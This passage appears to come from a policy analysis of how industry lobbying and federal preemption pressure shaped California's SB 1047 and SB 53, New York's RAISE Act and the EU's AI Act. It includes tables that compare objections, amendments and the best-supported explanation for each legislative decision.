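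The table compares the letter's main objections with the bill that the legislature passed in August.

| Objection in the May 2024 letter | Result by the end of August |
|---|---|
| The Division's remit was too broad and unclear | Wiener abolished the Division and gave some of its tasks to an existing agency |
| Developers had to certify safety under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statements of compliance replaced the certificates |
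| The bill covered models that merely performed as well as the largest ones | Removed |
| Courts could order a developer to delete a model | The bill no longer listed deletion, but courts could still issue orders |
| Developers could be liable for what others did with their models | Narrowed, but kept |
| Developers needed the ability to shut models down | Kept |
| Operators of computing clusters had to check their customers | Kept |
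| The federal government should set the rules | Rejected |

Some of these changes have a documented link to industry pressure. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) explains that removing the perjury provision addressed concerns that criminal penalties could be misused. Calvin does not name the stakeholders whose complaints led to the Division's removal, but Anthropic was probably among them, since it had asked for the removal three weeks earlier.

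The trade groups got the same concession but did not change their minds. On 23 August the Chamber was still leading the opposition and promoting a study predicting that much of California's AI industry would close or leave, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). Some opponents had never focused on the Division. Y Combinator, an investor that wrote on behalf of dozens of AI start-ups, was mainly concerned about liability for misuse, the compute threshold, the shutdown requirement and vague wording, and the first three were still in the bill that reached Newsom.

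*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a September 2025 Transformer article, claims that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure" when he vetoed SB 1047. This is plausible, because many companies and investors opposed the bill, but the article offers no direct evidence of his motives. It also quotes Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry".

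The veto more clearly influenced the next bill. Wiener's first version of SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers, and he added the wider safety duties only after Newsom's experts had published their report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). He announced the expansion with the words "No liability" and did not propose another Frontier Model Division. Having just lost a bill to a veto, he had good reason to avoid its most controversial parts, even without a new request from industry.

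Transformer reports that companies then lobbied against SB 53 more quietly, mostly in meetings with Wiener's office. They complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI did not get this exemption, although SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports.

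That August, two new political funds also began campaigning against AI regulation. Meta created one, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other. Wiener's September amendments removed the audit requirement. The Assembly committee linked those amendments as a whole to opponents' concerns, but no public document shows that a particular company asked Wiener to remove the requirement.

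The link between industry lobbying and changes to the law is weaker still in New York. Industry groups campaigned against the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul did not attribute her changes to them. She wrote that the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", a criticism that companies had also made of SB 1047.

Legislators in Europe and the American states both faced lobbying, so lobbying alone cannot explain why Europe gave its regulator more power. Its effect depended more on whether the officials being lobbied could block a bill on their own. California's trade groups could warn the governor about lost jobs and tax revenue in the industry's home state, and he could veto a bill by himself. France and Germany had similar reasons to protect their developers in 2023, but they had to persuade other governments and the Parliament.

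### Did Washington force the states to retreat?

Federal pressure cannot explain the removal of the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. Wiener removed it in August 2024, almost a year before the Senate voted on a moratorium on state AI laws and 16 months before the president issued an executive order against them. Some members of Congress opposed SB 1047, but they were trying to persuade California rather than override it.

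At that time, the trade groups instead argued that California should wait for national standards. They pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so California would have had to start again if it had relied on it.

The moratorium would have prevented states and local governments from enforcing most of their AI-specific rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in early July 2025, the same week Wiener announced his expansion of SB 53. When he deleted the bill's audit requirement two months later, companies were still complaining about conflicting state laws, and Congress could still have revived the moratorium.

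New York's legislators had dropped the audit requirement from the RAISE Act by 9 June, while Congress was still considering the moratorium. The proposed moratorium could therefore have influenced them, but it would have threatened the whole act, with or without an audit requirement. MultiState's explanation, that people worried about the audit's cost and effectiveness, fits the deletion better.

The executive order of 11 December 2025 is a more plausible influence on New York's later amendments. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the Department of Justice could sue, and the administration could try to withhold federal money. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for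 AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

Copying California's rules helped New York answer the complaint that every state required something different. It did less to protect the law against another argument Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to make, that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Hochul's amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the disclosure duties and added new ones, which was an odd choice if her main aim was to protect the law in court. The order probably made matching California more attractive, but Hochul's complaint about vague duties is the better-documented reason.

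In 2026 the administration increased the pressure by calling on Congress, in a national policy framework, to override state laws, including those on "AI development". New York still finished its amendments that March, and in July Illinois went further by requiring annual audits. Reuters reported that by November Trump was saying guardrails were acceptable, but Bloomberg reported that he had also told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He made these remarks after all the decisions compared here.

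The possibility of federal action still mattered indirectly, because opponents of a state bill could always argue that the federal government should handle the problem, whether or not it was doing so. No higher government could override the EU's law, so opponents there had to argue about what the law should contain.

### Which explanation fits which decision?

The Commission's existing role and the EU's voting rules best explain the difference between Europe and the American states. The Commission was already a model for central enforcement, and the governments that preferred self-regulation could not impose it alone. In the United States, governors could insist on weaker laws by themselves, so companies had strong reasons to focus on influencing them and the bills' sponsors.

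| Decision | Best-supported explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The EU gives central powers to the Commission, 2023–2024 | Experience with competition and platform law, and no veto for three governments | How much each of these mattered in the final negotiations |
| Wiener removes the Frontier Model Division, August 2024 | Complaints about overhead, probably including Anthropic's | How much of the concern was about cost |
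| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | His objections to its scope and evidence | Whether industry pressure mattered more |
| New York's legislature drops the audit, by June 2025 | Doubts about its cost and effectiveness | Who raised them |
| Wiener deletes SB 53's audit, September 2025 | Opponents' concerns about the bill | Who objected to the audit itself |
| New York rewrites the RAISE Act, December 2025 to March 2026 | Hochul's demand for more specific duties and the example of SB 53 | How much industry lobbying and the executive order influenced her |
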